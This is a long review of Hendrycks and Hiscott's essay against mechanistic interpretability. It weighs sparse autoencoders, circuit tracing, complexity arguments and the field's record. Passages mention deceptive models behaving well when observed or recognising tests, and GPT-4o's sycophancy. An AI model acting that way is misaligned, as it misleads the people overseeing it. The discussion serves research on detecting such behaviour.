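# Hendrycks and Hiscott's "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability"

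## The essay, its occasion and its main claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and interactions that cause it. The network is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text instead of writing their inner workings by hand, so even the developers generally cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that more than a decade of this research had yielded almost nothing and that it should get fewer resources. They preferred representation engineering (RepE), in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then read or change those patterns.

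"The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" appeared on 15 May 2025 in AI Frontiers, an online publication launched and funded by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks founded and directs. AI Frontiers labels the essay "Guest Commentary", which is a little odd because it lists Hendrycks as its editor-in-chief. Laura Hiscott is a staff writer there who studied physics and then worked in science communication, according to the publication's profile. The essay recommends representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped introduce in a 2023 paper. It is therefore not a neutral assessment, though this has no bearing on whether its arguments are sound.

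### The basic terms

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). A language model splits the question into words and pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of neurons. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, called its activation, for each input it processes. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. Finally, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and "Austin" gets the highest.

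The question never mentions Texas, so the model may have represented Texas internally, or it may only have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found both here. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

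Some features have their own neuron, which makes them easy to find. But when Anthropic's founders turned to language models in 2021, they found that the vast majority of neurons each responded to several unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap features in order to store more of them than they have neurons.

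A toy case shows how that can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activations are a point on a plane, and it has to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To read off one feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, and a cut-off at zero removes the false readings. If two features are present at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in text. The drawback is that the first neuron now takes part in all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will see them mixed together.

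A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the basic design, it turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, then uses *f* to build a reconstruction *x̂*. Training makes the following quantity small:

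‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (the sum of the entries of *f*)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once (no entry of *f* can be negative), and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each dictionary entry by looking at which texts activate it, often using an AI model to do the naming. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. It also artificially turned up one feature to produce "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs.

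A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a text is about Texas. It takes less compute than a sparse autoencoder, but it can detect only properties that researchers thought to look for and could supply examples of. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because researchers don't have to choose the features beforehand.

### March and April 2025

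In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and moved effort away from them. A month later, Amodei called for much more work on interpretability across the field, including at Google DeepMind.

Amodei's long-run aim was a "brain scan" for the most advanced models that would have a high probability of finding a tendency to lie or seek power, or a vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. Amodei wrote that he "would bet strongly in favor" of interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In a footnote, he added that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the results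 of the scan, since the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

Amodei thought the work was urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before he expected the MRI to be ready. He considered it "basically unacceptable" to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He argued that watching their behaviour would not be enough, because a deceptive model can behave well when observed, and compared it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He urged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more into interpretability, and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China would leave time for interpretability to mature.

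Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. The 30 million features were a small fraction of perhaps a billion or more, and Anthropic had found only a few circuits, by hand, though he expected there to be millions. His main evidence of practical use was an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others had to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the tools were needed.

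### Two versions of the first sentence

Hendrycks and Hiscott open with news from DeepMind, in a sentence that has two versions. In the newsletter, DeepMind "was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". On the AI Frontiers website, DeepMind researchers were deprioritizing "work on sparse autoencoders, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". The podcast notes from the day of publication, available in MyPodcastData's episode list, have the newsletter's wording. So the broad version probably came first and someone narrowed it on the website, which carries no correction notice.

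The narrow version is the accurate one. Later in the essay, in both versions, Hendrycks and Hiscott tie DeepMind's decision to sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the DeepMind team explained that it had deprioritised the technique because its usefulness did not seem to justify how much the field was investing in it, "not because we thought the technique was useless".

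A good deal hangs on the difference. If one of the leading laboratories had given up on mechanistic interpretability, that would be an expert verdict on the whole field, and strong support for planning as if the field will fail. A laboratory that stops favouring one tool and carries on with others has delivered a verdict on the tool. It may even be a sign of health, since the researchers tested their own favourite method and acted on the result. (The same December account describes a wider move during 2025 away from complete reverse-engineering, so the broad sentence looks less wrong in hindsight than it was in May.)

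### Four claims

The essay runs several arguments together, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. It separates fairly cleanly into four claims.

1. **Complexity makes short mechanistic explanations of large models unlikely.** Hendrycks and Hiscott class AI models with the weather, living things and the human mind: systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, whose important properties appear only in the whole. Meteorologists do not track molecules. The authors also argue from size. An advanced model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. And a summary that leaves out rare cases leaves out the ones where risks often arise.

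2. **The record is very poor.** Companies and institutes have put "talent and millions of dollars" into interpretability for a decade and a half, and the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The authors support this with five cases, which run from early methods for explaining image classifiers to sparse autoencoders.

3. **Top-down methods work better.** A bottom-up researcher starts from neurons and circuits and works up; a top-down researcher starts from high-level concepts and behaviour and works down. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep much the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation between the parts is more informative than any part alone. They add a list of uses to which "we" have put representation engineering, among them making models more honest and making them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

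4. **Resources should shrink, and safety strategy should assume failure.** Funding should follow the track record and not "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In planning, "we should assume it will not work out".

Hendrycks and Hiscott are less confident in their argument about complexity than in their argument about the field's track record. They hedge nearly every sentence about complexity ("likely intractable", "seems unlikely"), and they argue only against explanations that are both complete and brief. A partial explanation of one behaviour, like the Dallas circuit, could survive that argument. They barely hedge about the track record, where they call the returns from "interpretability" "roughly nonexistent". They omit the word "mechanistic" there, although they present representation engineering as interpretability too, so the sentence read literally would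 count against their own alternative. They must mean mechanistic interpretability, but then it is fair to ask whether all five cases belong to it.

The case for cutting the field's resources depends on the other three claims. A poor record alone is weak evidence about a young field, and neural networks had a poor record for decades. The complexity argument is supposed to explain why the poor record is likely to continue, and the success of top-down methods shows where the money could go instead. If either fails, the recommendation is weaker, though it could still hold. The recommendation is also hard to assess because Hendrycks and Hiscott never estimate how much the field receives or how much it should.

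The essay closes by suggesting that the field persists because AI researchers are mathematically inclined, and such people are drawn to the ideal of a complete, nuts-and-bolts understanding. This may be true of some researchers, but it is not evidence about whether the research can succeed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott do not oppose interpretability as such, and they write that researchers "do not have to cease all exploration of mechanistic interpretability". They also keep Amodei's metaphor. They observe that a real MRI scan shows blood flow and the brain areas involved in certain tasks but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so an "MRI for AI" might well be a top-down tool. This is a good point, because although Amodei wrote of a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, the check-up he described is meant to detect problems, and a tool could do that without explaining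 everything. The two sides' goals are closer than the essay's title suggests.

### Reception

The field's best-known researchers, such as Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Lee Sharkey, do not seem to have replied to the essay by name. Their relevant replies address the sceptical position in general.

The little direct response to the essay came from readers. *SAE vs. RepE*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, was started by a reader who could not see why the two approaches should compete, and who cited Golden Gate Claude and the Dallas circuit as encouraging results. One respondent defended further research on the known defects of sparse autoencoders but did not address Hendrycks's argument, citing lack of time. The same respondent admired the Dallas paper but saw a problem with its experiment. To make the model swap Texas for China,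 Anthropic's researchers had multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the method had cleanly isolated "Texas", multiplying its features by zero should have been enough.

A commenter on the newsletter questioned the line between bottom-up and top-down research. The commenter's group had studied a small language model after further training on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 features specific to that training, 13 had no causal effect on the model's predictions, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But the group also found five clusters of features that were active together, and three of these had effects 2 to 7 times as large as that of the best single feature. If that holds up, a bottom-up tool led to the kind of distributed pattern that top-down researchers look for. This is weak evidence, since it is one informal report about one small model.

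Among researchers, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts came closest to a point-by-point answer, though he didn't mention the essay. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argued that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, since people designed and built them, and that interpretability had already led to better models. He conceded that he still had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also make "a serious long-term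 investment in interpretability", because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

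## Can a very complex model be explained briefly enough to be useful?

Hendrycks and Hiscott offer their argument from complexity as an "intuition" about why mechanistic interpretability might be too lofty a goal. It has four premises, and the last two are much stronger than the first two.

### Premise 1: complex systems are best studied at a high level

Large language models are clearly complex systems in Hendrycks and Hiscott's sense, but the comparisons with weather, organisms and minds may not show how to study language models.

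The weather is the weakest of the three comparisons. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because they are more or less interchangeable, and averages such as temperature and pressure keep almost everything that matters to a forecast. But training gives each neuron in a network its own weights, so an average over all of them would lose most of what the network has learned.

Organisms are a closer match. Biologists have explained a great deal about animals by starting from molecules and cells, although starting from subatomic particles would indeed be hopeless. In sickle-cell disease, one changed building block in the protein haemoglobin makes the molecules stick together in fibres. The fibres bend the red blood cells, and the bent cells block small blood vessels. Someone who studied only the patient as a whole could list the symptoms but not explain what causes them.

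Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer the charge of reductionism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon, and the parts can be of any size. A neuron's firing may be one step in a larger mechanism, and also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. No level is more mechanistic than another. In a footnote that cites Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, Williams and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the word "reductionist".

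If a mechanism can exist at any level, a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons can be part of one, and representation engineering seems mechanistic too. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept this and still say that researchers have put too much work into the lowest levels.

Few psychologists try to trace behaviour to individual neurons, partly because they can't. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, or run the brain twice from the same state. With a neural network, researchers can record every weight and activation, change any of them and run it again. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda described one such experiment, called activation patching. Researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but overwrite the activations in one part of the model with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from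 baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

But having access to a network's internals is not the same as understanding them. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers already know everything about a network at the level of its arithmetic and still do not understand it. A reader with experience in neuroscience made a related objection in the comments on Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The reader wrote that easier experiments are an important advantage but do not solve the fundamental problems that have held neuroscience back. The comparison with minds therefore still partly holds, because better access makes the task easier but does not show that anyone can finish it.

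### Premise 2: people cannot explain their own choices

A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why. Hendrycks and Hiscott connect this with Polanyi's paradox, the philosopher's observation that "we know more than we can tell". They argue that if people struggle to explain their own reasoning, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI's.

But the driver's failure is one of self-report, which mechanistic interpretability does not depend on. Most cyclists, to take one of Polanyi's own examples, cannot say how they keep their balance, yet an observer can work out that they steer towards the side on which they are falling. An experimenter could study the driver similarly, by offering the same two spaces hundreds of times and moving the tree or the neighbouring car. This would be slow, and the driver would remember the earlier trials, whereas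 a network can start from the same state every time.

Part of the premise holds despite this distinction. Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the driver's choice had countless causes, and measuring from outside can't shorten that list. Nanda conceded this to 80,000 Hours. When a model answers "basketball" to the question about Jordan, it probably looks up the fact, but it may also crudely associate the word "Jordan" with basketball, lean towards common sports in general, and have some machinery that keeps the answer in English. Nanda compared a full account to knowing that someone is speaking 1% faster than normal because they lost half an hour of sleep.

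In practice, whether a brief explanation is useful depends on how evenly the causes contribute to the model's answer. If three causes account for most of it, researchers can name those three and ignore the rest, but if ten thousand contribute equally, there may be nothing useful to name. Researchers can find out which case applies by experiment, but only for one behaviour at a time.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that it is only an assumption that processes humans can grasp underlie AI reasoning. They are right, and some defenders of the field agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

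### Premise 3: a terabyte will not fit into a kilobyte

The factor of a billion comes from dividing a terabyte (10¹² bytes) by a kilobyte (10³ bytes, or about 170 words of English). Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a model with so short an explanation could itself be far smaller. In support, they quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

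This argument is close to conclusive against a short explanation of the *whole* model. A text that let readers work out the model's answer to every question would itself be a model. A kilobyte is too small to hold the information in a language model, since even a list of the world's countries and their capitals takes three or four kilobytes.

The size of a network is not a reliable guide to the complexity of what it computes, however. Nanda once took apart a small model that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. He told 80,000 Hours that he had no idea beforehand what he would find, and that it turned out to be trigonometry. In outline, such a model turns a number *a* into an angle θ*a* = 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the number of hours on the clock and *k* is a whole number. It does the same with *b*, then combines them using the identity

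cos(θ*a* + θ*b*) = cos θ*a* · cos θ*b* − sin θ*a* · sin θ*b*

A full turn leads back to the same angle, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. That description is a few hundred bytes long, and a programmer could replace the network with a single line of code. So the consequence that Hendrycks and Hiscott find implausible does sometimes occur. But this was a toy model, and its task already had a short definition, which language does not have.

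A single decision can have a short explanation even if the whole model doesn't. "The model went from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and 'capital' to Austin" is under a hundred bytes long. It is short because it leaves out nearly everything else in the model, and it need not get longer as the model gets bigger. Hinton's remark doesn't apply to explanations like this. Even if there is no simple rule for recognising pedestrians, there may be a simple reason why a system missed one, such as a dark coat against a dark wall.

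Nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind, either. A library with a 100-byte description of each of 10 million neurons would take up one gigabyte, which is a thousandth of the size of the model and a million times the size of the paragraph. Reading it all would take a person more than five years of full-time work, but a researcher could search it for "deception" in seconds. Premise 3 does not count against such a library, because nobody claims that it would fit in short-term memory.

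The library would also describe parts without describing how they interact. Ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs, and describing each pair in 100 bytes would take 5 petabytes, five thousand times the size of the model. The library could therefore explain the model only if most interactions were negligible for any given behaviour, or if researchers could group the neurons into far fewer units. A single short description of a polysemantic neuron is also likely to be wrong or incomplete.

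In August 2025, Christopher Potts responded to a more general version of the premise, that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them must grow too, until the explanations are useless. He answered with his comparison to living things, which biologists study despite their complexity, and added that neural networks are human-made, closed and deterministic. He granted that current approaches might fail and called the sceptical position "a call to action".

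This is a fair reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that good explanations stay short. People designed the training procedure and the layout of the network, but training produced the weights that need explaining. Determinism doesn't help much either, since a deterministic program can behave in ways that have no short description. A better answer is that how long an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour requires a far more precise one.

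### Premise 4: compression loses the edge cases

The essay's argument is strongest on this demand for precision. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by finding its core features. But they worry about the "long tail" of unusual and often risky cases, since much of a model's complexity exists to handle them. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

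Nanda largely agrees. In his post on deceptive AI, he described models as having some clean structure and a massive, messy tail of odd heuristics and special cases (Nanda, 2025). He guessed that important capabilities, including deception, lie in the clean part, but was not sure. He also thought it extremely hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

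One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. One reply in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* estimated that the best existing explanations account for only something like 20–50% of the small parts of models they set out to explain. Another warned that sparse autoencoders can carry unexplained information into their reconstructions, for instance through the exact strengths of the features, so even the "understood" part might contain things researchers hadn't understood.

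Nanda proposes that we stop expecting certainty from interpretability and use it alongside other safeguards. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and a check on activations misses 30%. If the two fail independently, only 3% get past both, but if the check also misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing. So a mediocre check on activations can be valuable without a complete explanation of the model, as long as it catches some of the dangerous models that the tests miss.

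Nanda conceded a lot when he told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expected interpretability to explain enough of a model to rule out deception. He didn't think any other method could guarantee this either, and compared it to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. He also didn't want people to infer that the field should shrink massively. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. His forecast was about human researchers, and he said he couldn't reason well about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

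Premise 4 is therefore a strong objection to Amodei's hope of a highly reliable brain scan, but a much weaker one to partial understanding. It doesn't favour top-down methods, because representing honesty by a single direction in a model's activations is also a drastic compression and can leave out the exceptions.

### Computational irreducibility

In a stronger version of the complexity argument, some critics expect advanced AI agents acting in the world to be computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn their future state is to let them run. Ecosystems often seem to be like this, whereas astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every day in between. If the critics are right, nobody could predict an agent's behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it in exactly the environment it will meet, which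 developers usually can't specify in advance.

This is a serious objection to predicting an agent's long-term conduct from its circuits, but a weaker one to explaining that conduct. A developer can find out what a model will answer by asking it, so interpretability is more useful for questions that the answer leaves open, such as whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Ecologists can often explain changes they could not have predicted, which suggests that researchers might do the same for an agent's misbehaviour.

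Irreducible systems can still allow coarse predictions, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. That fits the high-level study that the essay recommends, but coarse predictions are usually limited in scope and of little help with rare individual cases. The critics also reach their view of AI largely by analogy with biology and have not proved that trained networks are irreducible.

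### The hardness of finding circuits

Researchers have proved results about a narrower question, which is how much computation it takes to find a circuit. One task considered in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) is to take a network, an input and a number *u*, and find a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input, or report that none exists.

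They proved that the yes-or-no version of this task is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every possible set is impractical, since even 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The task remains hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

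A circuit that matches the network on *every* input is even harder to find. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on the researchers' test data and fail elsewhere, which is a more exact version of premise 4. The difficulty affects control as well as description, because they also proved that it is NP-hard to find a small set of neurons that changes the output when researchers switch them off or overwrite them.

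The proofs concern the worst case, so they show that some networks are hard to search without showing that the networks people train are among them. They cover multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of the transformers behind today's language models. They treat single neurons as the units, so researchers who work with features or larger components face a different search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, though they say the evidence so far is against it.

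Some of the hard problems are more manageable than they sound. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem, and existing solvers often work well in practice. Researchers can also settle for a weaker result. Adolfi and colleagues define a "quasi-minimal" circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. Researchers can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron removed. The remaining circuit still produces the original output, and the restored neuron is essential to it. With *n* neurons, this takes at most *n* runs.

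Such a circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful, and it isn't guaranteed to work on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method, which deletes components whose removal barely affects behaviour, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. They write that their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Whether an imperfect circuit is useful depends on the network and the purpose, so a worst-case proof can't settle the question.

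## The record of mechanistic methods and whether they scale

Hendrycks and Hiscott cited five cases in AI Frontiers as evidence that interpretability had produced almost nothing. Most of the original results are somewhat better than their article suggests, though none was a major success.

### Guessing a neuron's job from examples

Two of the cases, feature visualisation and the "BERT illusion", depend on the same idea. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, look for something those inputs have in common, and assume the neuron detects it.

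Feature visualisation adjusts an image until it activates part of a network as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from these synthetic images. They studied feature maps in the image classifier Inception V1. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Participants saw synthetic images for one feature map, then chose which of two photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time. When they were instead shown real photographs that activated the map, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

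Hendrycks and Hiscott reproduce a picture from this paper to illustrate their doubts about the technique. But guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic images took people almost two-thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score. They did worse than reference photographs, a simpler tool that is just as bottom-up. The essay also suggests that the good examples are cherry-picked, yet participants did about as well on randomly chosen feature maps as on ones picked for being easy to interpret. The test was generous, though, because the two photographs participants chose between came from the extremes of the map's range. In a second experiment, people who saw only one reference image scored 65% when it was synthetic and 73% when it was a photograph.

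The BERT result is worse for the method. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) chose random neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each one. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events on particular dates, and those from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, against 14% of randomly drawn sets, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

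Hendrycks and Hiscott report this fairly. It also shows a weakness in the image experiment, where the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. The experiment would therefore have missed a feature map that represented something else in other kinds of picture.

The BERT result is limited evidence about neurons for two reasons. Its "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence, whereas most researchers now use the word for units inside the layers. And the illusion was just as strong for random directions, meaning random weighted combinations of those numbers. This is a warning for top-down researchers too, since they interpret directions, although they choose theirs using labelled examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common, and they advised testing every interpretation on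 several datasets.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite "a 2020 paper" that found such maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. The paper is from 2018, and its findings were more mixed.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. This erases what the network learned, so a saliency map that stays the same can't be showing it. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. Plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, and so did GradCAM. Some other techniques were harder to judge because their maps still looked right after the underlying values had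 changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, produces pictures much like those of the techniques that failed.

The essay is right about Guided Backpropagation, which it names in a caption, but wrong to treat saliency maps as one method that failed. Even the verdict on Guided Backpropagation is open to some doubt. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) modified the test to use images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and the technique passed.

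Saliency maps are also a strange choice for an essay about mechanistic interpretability. They relate the output to the input without identifying which parts of the network produce the output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts saliency methods and mechanistic methods under separate headings, and many researchers would do the same.

### How Chinchilla picks a letter

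Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger case with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it finds the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it knows the answer. Only the largest model they tried had this skill. Chinchilla scored 68% when it had to give the letter, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about what guessing would give.

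Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, which move information between words, and 80 blocks of neurons. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and block added directly to the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 blocks supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To check this, they ran the model on one question and replaced the activations of those 45 components with their activations from another question. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

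Lieberum and colleagues had less success working out what the components compute. The most interesting heads attend to the label of the correct option and copy it to the output. They compressed the way each head finds that label into three dimensions, which seemed to represent "nth item in a list". This description still worked when they changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence, but it recovered only a third to a half of the effect when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

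Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the identified nodes did worse after a slight change of format. Strictly, Lieberum and colleagues' compressed description of a few attention heads did worse, and the slightest changes did no harm. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the explanation was partial, as Lieberum and colleagues said themselves. The essay adds that the work took months, which is a lot of labour to explain how a model picks one of four letters.

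### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

The case that did most to change researchers' minds came from DeepMind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that mattered outside interpretability research. They chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

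Classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. The researchers had expected them to do well, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where the score is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new requests. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

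The one success was finding a flaw in the data. When the researchers looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two groups by detecting question marks. The researchers cleaned up the data for both methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

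Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the main result showed. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do worse in this comparison, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the change of priorities rested on more than this experiment. The researcher cited several other failed attempts at practical tasks, the growing number of known defects in sparse autoencoders, and successes that seemed contrived.

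Marks's objection is good, but it doesn't help the field much. He also said that when a simple method beats an interpretability tool, people should usually think less of interpretability in general, and he counted a linear probe used only as a classifier as a simple method. On that view, the result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott more broadly than they claimed.

### What the five cases leave out

The five cases are enough to call the record disappointing, but they only weakly support "roughly nonexistent", because one isn't mechanistic and two others include partial successes. The selection also omits the most ambitious work available at the time.

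Seven weeks before the essay appeared, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method, which works roughly as follows.

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret.
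2. They run a prompt through the substitute. They add a correction for whatever it gets wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the real model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then delete the minor contributions. What remains is an "attribution graph".
4. They group related features by hand and label the groups.
5. They suppress or add features in the real model, to see whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

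The Dallas circuit came from this work. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise until it needed a rhyme, but they found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

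This is hard to reconcile with the essay's subtitle, which says that the field "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior". Reading the poem would not have revealed the plan. But Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were the successes. Even in those, they believed they had captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the Dallas example, a shortcut to "Austin" operated alongside the two-step route. Hendrycks and Hiscott could also fairly reply that an insight about couplets has not made any model safer.

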